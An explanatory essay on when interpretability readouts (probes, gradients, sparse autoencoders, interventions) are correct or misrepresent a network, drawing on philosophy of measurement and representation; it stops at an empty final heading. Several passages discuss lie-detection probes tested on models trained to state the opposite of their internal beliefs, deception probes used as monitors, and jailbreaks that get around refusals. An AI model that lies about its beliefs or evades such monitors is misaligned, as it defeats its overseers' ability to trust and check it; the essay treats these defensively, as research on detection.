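# What makes an interpretability readout correct or misrepresenting

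## What is a readout, and what can it be right or wrong about?

Interpretability is the attempt to explain, in terms a person can understand, what happens inside a neural network. A network's internals are numbers, often billions of them, so researchers rarely look at them directly. Instead, they compute something smaller, such as a score, a heat map over an image, or a list of active concepts with a short description of each. An interpretability readout is any function of a network's internals whose result people take as evidence about the network or its input. Developers would like to use readouts to check, for example, whether a language model outputs statements that it internally treats as false, so they need to know when a readout is correct. Errors usually come from what people conclude from the result, and seldom from the arithmetic, so one has to know what the conclusion is about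 before asking whether it is correct.

### Layers and activations

A neural network receives its input, such as a sentence, as a list of numbers and transforms that list through a series of arithmetic steps called layers. The list that a layer returns for a given input is the activation at that layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a recursion in which the zeroth activation is the input x, each later one is a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the last one is the output. Each function f is determined by numbers called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good, but it doesn't assign meanings to the activations between input and output.

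Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation for every token at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to the activation it received and passes on the total. This running total is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. Researchers often attach readouts to the residual stream.

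We can picture an activation, which is a list of numbers, as a point in space. Two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, and 4,096 numbers give a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed weighting of the entries.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from an activation. A researcher collects activations for inputs whose property is already known, and a training procedure picks a list of weights w and a single number b so that

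p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

comes out near 1 when the property is present and near 0 when it is absent. Here h is the activation, w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and the sigmoid σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A linear probe measures an activation's position along one direction. For example, a probe with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −0.4 maps the activation h = (1.5, 0.4) to w·h + b = 3 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.2, and the sigmoid of 2.2 gives a reading of 0.90. For h = (0.2, 1), the sum is −1 and the reading is 0.27. Adding (1, 2) to either activation doesn't change its reading, because (1, 2) is perpendicular to w. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where activations have 4,096 dimensions, changes in the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to w don't affect the reading.

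### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of the input for how much it contributed to an output. The simplest score is the gradient, ∂y/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the output y changes when input xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. For an image classifier, this gives one number per pixel, which Barez and colleagues describe as an estimate of how sensitive the prediction is to that pixel. Computing the gradient requires no further training or known answers, since it follows from the network's weights.

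Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 0.5x₂, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1.5 and the gradient map is (2, −0.5). Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises y by 0.02, and raising x₂ by the same amount lowers y by 0.005. At the input (0, 1), the ReLU outputs zero, so the map is (0, 0.5). The scores differ between the two inputs because a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one input. Researchers also compute gradients with respect to internal components instead of pixels or words, and other attribution methods use more elaborate formulas.

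### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone has chosen in advance. It is hard to list everything an activation contains by reading its entries (neurons) one at a time, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that researchers propose as a unit of what the network represents, and it has a strength on each input.

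How much a layer appears to hold depends on the decoder used to read it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition, in which a layer has room for one number h but must carry two yes-or-no features, f₁ and f₂, each present independently with small probability p. The layer can store h = f₁ − f₂, so that 1 stands for the first feature, −1 for the second and 0 for neither. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both features except when both are present, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is. That happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs if each feature appears once in a hundred. A purely linear decoder accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

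In any number of dimensions, feature directions that outnumber the dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so a reading along one of them picks up some of the others. This is called interference. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition, the representation of more features than dimensions, is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that respond to several features do not establish it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions each align with one neuron, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular.

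If activations really are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network for doing this. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over many activations.

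The encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of strengths, one for each direction in a learned dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up to get the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the loss, whose first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths and charges a price λ for them, which pushes most of them to zero. (Some newer designs drop the price and simply cap the number of nonzero strengths.)

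This example uses an arrangement from Shi and colleagues, with three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder and decoder both use these directions, with b_enc and b_dec at zero and λ = 0.1. The activation (−1, 1.73) is twice d₂. Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, so the ReLU gives z = (0, 2, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect. The loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. For the activation d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), the reconstruction is half the correct size, and the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder of any kind can distinguish that activation from one with no features present.

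Real dictionaries are far larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 directions on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model whose activations each have 2,304 numbers. Between 80 and 320 of the directions were active at a time.

### Interventions

Probes, gradients and SAEs analyze the network without changing it. An intervention changes an activation and runs the later layers on the altered version. Ablation removes something from the activation, for instance by setting one feature's strength to zero. Steering adds a direction to it. Patching replaces it with values the network computed for a different input.

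### Raw output, label and claim

In 2024 Anthropic trained an SAE on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a unit that became active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. Chalmers (2025) discusses this unit in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, and it shows how easily the word "readout" can cover a raw output, a label and a claim. The raw output is a number, the unit's strength on a given token. The label is the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge", which an interpreter attached after looking at the inputs that produced high numbers. In this study, Claude did much of the interpreting. The claim is what a reader takes the number to show, perhaps that the model is representing that particular bridge.

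The number, the label and the claim can each be wrong separately. The number may be exactly what the formula gives while the label is too narrow. Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate the unit too. Readers can also infer too much from a fair label. Another unit, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters its user. This activity does not show whether the model has the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal of being sycophantic, because it is possible to flatter people without having the concept.

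Automatically generated labels have the same gap. According to Joshi and colleagues, the usual evidence for such a label is that it predicts when the feature activates on new text. Readers tend to also want the feature to correspond to the concept in the label.

### What a claim can be about

A readout can be right or wrong about the input or the world the input describes, about the activation, or about the network's computation. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about another.

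The gap between the activation and the computation has received the most attention. A property is decodable if a specified class of readouts can recover it from the activation, and it is used if it affects what the network computes later. For Chalmers, information concerns what causes a state, while use concerns the state's effects. Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. They can decode the category of object a person is seeing from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*).

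Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts from a layer's activation whether a language model will refuse a request. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might carry some other concept that influences both the activation and the refusal. They recommend naming the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. For a claim about decodability, the estimand is a statistical association, while for a claim that the model uses the information, it is the change in output that would follow from changing the activation.

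A network can predict its data well through a different process from the one that produced the data, so Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as only a hypothesis about the world until there is independent evidence for it.

### A probe for truth

The best-known case in which all three targets matter is a probe that separates true sentences from false ones. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built sets of short, uncontroversial statements: "The city of [city] is in [country]", Spanish words with right and wrong translations, comparisons of numbers, and negated versions of some of these. They ran the statements through the LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activation at each statement's final punctuation mark.

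They had chosen that position by patching. They took a prompt that asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true and swapped in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token position and one layer at a time. They then measured how far each swap moved the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. The swaps that moved it included some at the end of the statement.

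One of their probes gives the reading σ(θ·h), where h is the activation minus the overall mean and θ is the average activation of the true statements minus the average of the false ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Wording does not explain this kind of transfer. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier trained only on the words of city statements and their negations scored 0.50, which is chance, on negated Spanish translations, while the probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99. Bürger and colleagues later got similar results from another model, Llama-3-8B. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), their classifier reached 94% accuracy using the activations of layer 12.

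Say such a probe returns 0.9 for "The city of Toronto is in Canada". A reader could take that in at least three ways.

A reading of 0.9 can be taken to mean that the sentence is true, or that it has a nine in ten chance of being true. This is a claim about the world, so we can check it against an atlas. Across many sentences with a reading of 0.9, about nine in ten should be true.

A readout can be interpreted as the claim that activations carry information about truth and that this activation falls on the same side as those of true sentences. Accuracy on new kinds of sentences is evidence for this claim, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that every true statement they used was also uncontroversial and widely believed, so their data can't distinguish truth from either property.

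A probe's readout can be taken to mean that the network treats a sentence as true and that its later layers use that classification. To test this, Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the model's activations on false statements. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model calls the false statement TRUE as confidently as it does true statements). In the 13-billion-parameter model, with city statements and their negations as training data, the difference-of-averages direction scored 0.85. A direction from logistic regression, the ordinary way of fitting a probe, scored 0.33. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on these sentences, so accuracy alone could not have shown which direction the network depends on more.

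One experiment gives some reason to expect networks to use truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and, much later, came to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. This does not show that a probe tracks what a full-sized model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 13 models whose training had led them to say the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. Both probes did much worse on these models than on models that lied because a prompt gave them a motive, and Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot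 support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

The probe's reading of a single sentence can also be right as one of the three claims and wrong as another. Suppose the probe returns 0.9 for "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", and suppose the network learned this error from its training text and answers questions accordingly. The reading is wrong about the world but right about the computation, so it is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model will say. The claim about the activation is harder to judge, because the 0.9 is computed from that activation and it is not obvious how it could be wrong about it.

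## Can a readout computed from the activations misrepresent them?

A readout arguably cannot misrepresent the activations it is computed from, because it is a fixed function of them. A probe's reading is σ(w·h + b), and once training has fixed w and b, the activation h completely determines the reading. For the small example probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.4, the reading is 0.90 only when 2h₁ − h₂ = 2.6. Someone who sees 0.90 and concludes that the activation lies on that line will be right, whatever the sentence was about. Gradients and SAE strengths are also fixed functions of a network's internals, so the argument applies to them too.

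Philosophers call this kind of connection natural meaning, a term from a 1957 paper by Paul Grice. In this sense, spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. Fred Dretske later gave a stricter account of the idea, which he called indication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes it, an event of type R indicates a condition C if C obtains and the probability of C given R is one, provided certain background conditions hold. "Misindication" is therefore impossible. A probe reading meets this definition better than spots do, because arithmetic guarantees the probability and the background conditions are essentially that the software works. If a bug feeds the probe activations from layer 11 instead of layer 12, the number indicates something about layer 11.

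A defender of this view can also explain away apparent errors. If the probe returns 0.9 for a popular falsehood, the defender can reply that the reading only ever indicated that the sentence was true or popular. The encyclopedia gives a similar example, in which a small fox causes Joan to believe that there is a cat nearby. If a mental state represents whatever causes it, Joan's belief was about "a cat or a small fox", and she made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem, and *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, applies it to neural networks. Suppose a direction in a network becomes active for horses and occasionally for a cow at night. A researcher who relies on correlation will describe the direction as responding to several unrelated things, when the network may have misrepresented the cow as a horse.

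The argument is sound for a probe's raw output, which shows only which line an activation lies on. But nobody trains a probe to find that out, and the reading can be wrong once it is taken to mean anything more.

### Indications and outcomes

People who study measurement have long dealt with the same gap. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) distinguishes an instrument's indications from measurement outcomes. An indication is the instrument's final state, such as a pointer position or the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object, such as that its mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. Inferring an outcome from an indication requires a model of how the instrument, the object and the surroundings interact. For example, a measuring rod grows longer in the heat, so its user has to correct for temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia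 of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the same indications can support different outcomes if people model the process differently.

A number can be calculated correctly from an activation and still lead to a false statement about it. If a thermometer in direct sunlight reads 38 degrees, the mercury is at the right height for its own temperature, but the statement that the air is at 38 degrees is wrong. Similarly, if a probe outputs 0.9, that number is an indication, and "this activation falls on the same side as those of true sentences" is an outcome. A calibration function connects the two by relating the quantity of interest, the indication and any outside influences. A researcher who fits a probe to statements about cities has calibrated it for those statements, at one layer and one token position. Anyone who applies it to a long conversation assumes that topic and length make no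 difference. If they do, the outcome can be false.

Checking an outcome requires some independent access to the quantity, which scientists once lacked for temperature. Ernst Mach pointed out that different fluids expand at different rates when heated, and that nobody could tell which one expanded evenly without already having a thermometer. Tal, following the historian Hasok Chang, describes how scientists improved the concept and the instruments together. They settled on air in the mid-nineteenth century after detailed experiments on how well thermometers with different fluids reproduced their results. Probing is at an earlier stage. Researchers can use an atlas to check whether a statement about a city is true, but they have no independent record of which statements a network treats as true. They can only check whether a probe fits with other evidence, such as other probes, the model's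 answers and the effects of interventions.

### Error as a failure of function

Dretske also wanted to allow for error, and in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" he explained it in terms of functions. On his account, a state represents something if it has the function of indicating it. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. A gauge stuck at "full" still has that function but fails to perform it, so it misrepresents an empty tank. Measles spots don't have the function of indicating measles, so they can't misrepresent it. Theories that explain content through functions are called teleosemantics.

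Dretske saw that it can be unclear what something has the function of indicating, and therefore whether it misrepresents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that respond to magnetic north and so direct them down into sediment with little oxygen. A person with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. The magnets have then misrepresented if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. The bacteria's evolution doesn't settle which function the magnets have, because the bacteria find the sediment by following the field.

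A truth probe has the same structure, because it can respond to truth only through the activation's position along one direction. It can fail if its function is to indicate that the network treats the sentence as true, but not if its function is only to indicate that position. Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways to detect the same distant feature, but a trained probe has only one way and cannot learn another. Dretske's general approach is also disputed by Godfrey-Smith (1992), who argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's later attempt to explain representation in terms of correlation and function fails.

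Probes have an advantage over bacteria in that people make probes for a purpose. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, discusses what he calls a two-bitser, the part of an American vending machine that accepts quarters. Certain metal slugs put it into the same internal state as a quarter does. For Dennett, it is a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector only because its designers, owners and users intend it to detect quarters. Panama once had a coin that standard machines could not distinguish from a quarter. If a soft-drink company there selects the device to accept that coin, accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, though nothing inside the device has changed.

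A probe's function could come from its training labels, its designer's aim or its user's purpose, and these can conflict. Suppose again that the network has learned the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the probe gives that statement a reading of 0.9. Training kept the weights w because they separated statements labelled true from statements labelled false. But in Marks and Tegmark's data, the true statements were also the widely believed ones, so the labels fit "true" and "widely believed" equally well and don't determine whether this 0.9 is an error. If the designer wanted a fact-checker, the reading is an error by that aim, though it is not an error for a user auditing what the network has learned.

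Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics gives a reason to look to the user, because it holds that a signal's meaning depends on what must be true for its consumers to do their job in the normal way. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps only if there is danger, so the slap means danger. An auditor who sends statements with low readings to a human reviewer as possible lies needs low readings to correspond to statements that the network treats as false. The correspondence only has to be good enough to make the procedure worth running, whereas Dretske's indication requires a probability of one, which is far more than one can expect of a probe for truth.

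So whether a readout is wrong depends partly on people's interests, because people choose what it is supposed to show. Once they have chosen, they don't decide whether it is correct, just as the company in Panama doesn't decide which coins are Panamanian.

Some readers of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I* would explain misrepresentation without appealing to functions. One suggests that a "horse" activation is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. For readouts, the two accounts largely agree, because using a readout for a purpose such as auditing involves making predictions. An auditor who concludes from a readout of 0.9 that the network treats a sentence as true expects certain answers from the model, but the model may not give them.

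### Wrong in the same way every time

A readout can be consistently wrong. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, starts from the statistical distinction between a reliable test, which gives much the same result each time, and a valid one, which measures what it should. If the SAT, an American college admissions test, tracked parents' income instead of aptitude, scores would still be stable from one sitting to the next. Her main example is colour. If objects are not really coloured, as some philosophers believe, then it is a mistake to see a car as red, but we make this mistake so regularly that it helps us find the car in a car park.

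Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, gives a stricter definition of reliable misrepresentation. A representation R reliably misrepresents a property P if R represents P, every use of R to ascribe P to something is false, and those uses reliably occur in a particular type of situation. Illusions don't meet this definition because the representations that produce them are right in most cases.

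The kind of error a bad truth probe makes depends on what its readings are taken to mean. Suppose a probe responds to how widely people believe a statement. If it is used to check facts, its errors would resemble illusions, since it would often be right, because many widely believed statements are true, but would fail predictably on popular myths. If an auditor instead takes a high reading to mean that the network treats the statement as true, and the network has no state that plays this role, every such claim is false. The auditor could retrain the probe with a different random seed and get the same readings, or find that it is highly accurate on new sentences, without discovering this problem.

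Consistent errors in a readout can show that the activations carry information. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained on early layers to distinguish a model's successes from its failures at judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On late layers, the probes' error rates were 86.1% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 86.3% for Gemma-4-E4B-It, where guessing would give 50%. Reversing each answer would therefore have made them right about 86% of the time. The late activations carried information about the distinction, but the calibration from early layers was wrong for them.

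Mendelovici criticizes theories on which a state represents whatever it tracks under the right conditions. These theories have trouble accounting for reliable misrepresentation because, under them, it tends to count as a correct representation of something else. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk when they rename a feature after whatever best predicts its activity. The new name may be accurate, but it can also hide a mistake the network is making.

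### When the network itself is wrong

An activation could itself be wrong about the input, and a good readout would then reproduce the error. To recognise this case, we need to know what it takes for an activation to misrepresent something. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for representation and a test for each. She divides a network into an upstream part, which turns an input s into an activation h(s), and a downstream part, which turns h(s) into an output that can be better or worse for some task D. By these criteria, activations represent a property Z if they carry information about Z (Information), the network uses this information to perform the task (Use), and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z (Misrepresentation).

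Probes are enough to test Information. The mutual information between the property and the activation is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss (the cross-entropy between its predictions and the labels) is never smaller than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees a minimum of information. If half of the sentences are true, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about truth.

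Testing Use requires an intervention. The downstream layers have no explicit reading of Z for a researcher to alter, so Harding uses successful probes as stand-ins for the ways those layers might decode it. Her "ablate" intervention makes all of these probes less certain about Z and leaves the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in an expected way, the network was using the information. Suppose a model choosing a verb to follow "the man with the children" gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". Removing information about grammatical number should bring these to about 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" might also make the output worse, but would suggest that the intervention had damaged something else.

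For Misrepresentation, Harding defines a "correct" intervention, which moves the predictions of all these probes closer to the true label, again without disturbing other properties. She measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the true label is certain and a probe gives it probability q, the divergence is −ln q, so raising q from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers it from 2.30 to 0.22. The activation misrepresented Z if the output now improves in an expected way. In her example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun should raise the probability that BERT gives to "grammatical". If the activations carry no information about parts of speech, they do not misrepresent the noun as a verb.

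Traditional teleosemantics derives functions from evolution. Language models did not evolve, so one might doubt that they can be wrong by any standard of their own. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) responds with Nicholas Shea's theory, in which functions can also come from learning, so training might supply them for a network. But training mostly rewards a language model for predicting text. If the Great Wall myth is common in that text, a model that treats it as true may predict well.

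Harding avoids this difficulty by specifying D's task. If D is answering factual questions, moving the Great Wall activation towards "false" should improve the output, so the activation misrepresents. If D is predicting text that repeats the myth, the same change could make the output worse. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. It also drops Misrepresentation from the list, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Even if something need not be capable of error to count as a representation, Harding's test for a particular error would still be useful.

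### A reading of 0.9 on a false sentence

A truth probe could return 0.9 for the Great Wall sentence for three different reasons. One possible explanation is that the network wrongly classifies the sentence as true, its later layers use the state that encodes this classification, and the probe reads that state correctly.

Alternatively, the probe may track another property, such as how often people repeat a statement, while the network classifies the sentence as false along a different direction. The property it tracks can be close to the one the researcher has in mind. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that information about whether a statement is coherent grows through a model's layers and predicts the model's own classification especially well at layers 17 and 18. The model often labels different kinds of incoherence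 "paradox", which suggests that it represents something broader than impossibility, roughly that a statement resists an ordinary reading. A researcher could easily mistake this for a representation of impossibility.

The remaining possibility is that the network has no state that plays the role of truth. A probe may still succeed by computing the answer itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains this using Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the contents of all 64 squares from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. In principle, the activations could have contained only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could have worked out the board from that list. Similarly, a large enough truth probe could learn facts about the world and apply them to activations that record only the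 words of a sentence.

These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Observation | Mistaken network | Probe tracks popularity | No truth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to questions that depend on the Great Wall sentence | Fit with its being true | May fit with its being false | No stable pattern across wordings |
| Readings for obscure truths that the model gets right | High | Low | Unreliable on new topics |
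| Moving the activation towards "false" along the probe's direction | The model stops treating the sentence as true | Little specific effect, though another direction has one | No direction has a specific effect |

The intervention is the most informative of these. Answers are weaker evidence because a model's answer can differ from what it treats as true, an assumption behind Cooney's lie-detection experiments. If the model is mistaken, lowering the reading from 0.9 to 0.1 should change its answers about the Great Wall sentence and about whether an astronaut on the Moon could see any building, but not its answer about the length of the wall. If nothing changes, the researcher can train new probes on statements for which truth and popularity differ, and repeat the intervention. If one of the new probes produced the expected changes, that would show that the original probe tracked something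 else. If none did, that would be evidence that the model has no truth state of the kind such probes could find.

The effect also has to be specific. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to check this by moving an activation in both directions along the line a probe has found and recording how the probabilities of the correct next token and a control token change. If both change equally, the intervention may only have disturbed the model.

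When Marks and Tegmark pushed the activations of false statements towards "true", the model's answers shifted the same way, which supports Use. The experiment doesn't show that any of those activations misrepresented truth, because the push was away from the right label. A "correct" intervention would have to start from statements that the model gets wrong.

### Omission and falsehood

A reading can be correct even if it leaves out almost everything about an activation. A linear probe, for example, ignores every direction perpendicular to its weights, so its reading would be the same if the network used those directions to represent that the sentence is a quotation or a joke.

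Assuming that a readout is complete can lead to false conclusions. If a probe for deception gives a low reading, the activation has a low position along the probe's direction. That doesn't establish that the network is representing no deception, because that claim is about the whole activation and the reading is evidence about only one direction. Readouts that return sentences can also add things that the activation doesn't contain.

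The format of a probe's raw output sometimes encourages the assumption that every statement is either true or false. An ordinary two-class probe divides a total probability of one between "true" and "false", which leaves none for statements that are neither. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, which compares six probing methods across 16 models, gives an example of a binary probe that classifies such statements as true or false.

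## What standards of correctness have been proposed?

Researchers have proposed several standards for judging whether a readout shows what it is supposed to show. Some concern what information an activation contains, or whether the network uses it. Others concern whether an explanation reflects how the network reached its output, whether the network behaves like a simpler causal model, or only whether the result helps people do something. A readout can meet one of these standards and fail another because they suit different claims.

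### Decodability and use

The least demanding standard is decodability, and whether a property meets it depends on the class of decoder. Suppose an activation has two entries, each either 1 or −1, and a property is present when the entries are equal. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four possible activations correctly, but a decoder that multiplies the entries together is always right.

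In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. On the loosest conception, a state represents anything it carries information about. This lets researchers study activations without arguing over definitions, but it rules out misrepresentation, as natural meaning does.

A stricter conception also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The retina's output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it further before a linear decoder could extract it. Researchers often treat linear decodability as a proxy for a usable format because they assume the next stage of processing can do roughly what a linear decoder can. If a linear probe fails, the information may be absent or in another format.

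Decodability is enough for someone who only wants to extract information. A probe that flags dangerous requests can be a good monitor even if the network ignores the information the probe relies on, as long as new requests resemble the probe's training examples. Explaining the network's behaviour also requires that the network use the information. Baker and colleagues don't rank these conceptions, since each suits different research.

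Evidence of use is also inconclusive, because a direction that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the activations may mix several concepts or push the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe steering as evidence of a "control handle", which is a weaker claim than saying the model represents the concept the direction is named after.

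### Pearl's ladder

Showing that information can be decoded from a model's representations requires different evidence from showing that the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues sort these kinds of evidence with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the next. They illustrate this by considering their refusal example at each rung. The model refuses some requests (y = 1) and complies with others (y = 0), and h is its representation of the prompt at some layer.

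On the rung of association, the question is whether h predicts refusal, or

p(y | h) ≠ p(y).

Suppose the model refuses 30% of all test prompts but 95% of those that produce a certain pattern in h. Like the refusal probe described earlier, this difference shows only that refusal can be decoded from the layer.

On the rung of intervention, a researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃ and compares

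p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y),

where "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of observing it. If refusals rise from 30% to 80%, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. But this may not be the only mechanism for refusal, since changing another part of the network might have the same effect. Nor does the result show that the intervention would work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

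Questions on the counterfactual rung concern a single case. For example, after a jailbreak x₀ succeeds, a researcher may want to know what value of h would have made the model refuse that prompt. An average across prompts can't answer this because individual prompts can respond differently. Refusals could rise from 30 to 80 out of 100 prompts because 55 switched to refusal and 5 switched away from it. A counterfactual answer supports a claim about that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the relevant variables depend on each other.

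Pearl's method for counterfactuals is to infer the unobserved factors behind what happened, change the variable, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the middle step, changing the variable. This seems too strict for the simplest case. If the random choice of words is fixed, nothing about a network's run is hidden, so rerunning the prompt with one activation changed shows what the output would have been. The problem remains for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had recognised the request as harmful, because someone has to decide what else in the activation would have been different. Joshi and colleagues say that when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers is an open question.

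They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing each claim's wording with the method behind it. Language models did most of the annotation. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. The gap was two rungs for 12.4% of claims, as when a paper reports a probing result by writing that the model "encodes" something. Researchers often use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", and treating such conventions more leniently lowered the 53.5% figure to 47%. The study therefore measures how easily readers could misunderstand the claims, not how many findings are wrong.

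### Identifiability

Evidence from the right rung can still fit several answers. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses an equivalence class if the available ways of interacting with the model can't distinguish them. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in a class and a different value for each class. Measuring it then determines the class, but not which hypothesis in that class is true.

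Their example is two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. People can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but they can with a magnet. So what is identifiable depends partly on which tests people can run.

Suppose a researcher finds a plane in activation space where an activation's position predicts refusal. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as its axes, and a point at (3, 4) on one pair of axes is at (5, 0) on another. Since the evidence doesn't favor any pair of axes, it doesn't justify labelling one axis "harmful" and the other "rude". To separate harmfulness from rudeness, the researcher would need further constraints or evidence, such as activations from requests that are harmful but polite and from others that are rude but harmless.

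How much has to be identifiable depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two classes only requires recovering the representation up to an affine transformation (one that may stretch, rotate or shift it). Steering requires finding the right subspace for a concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

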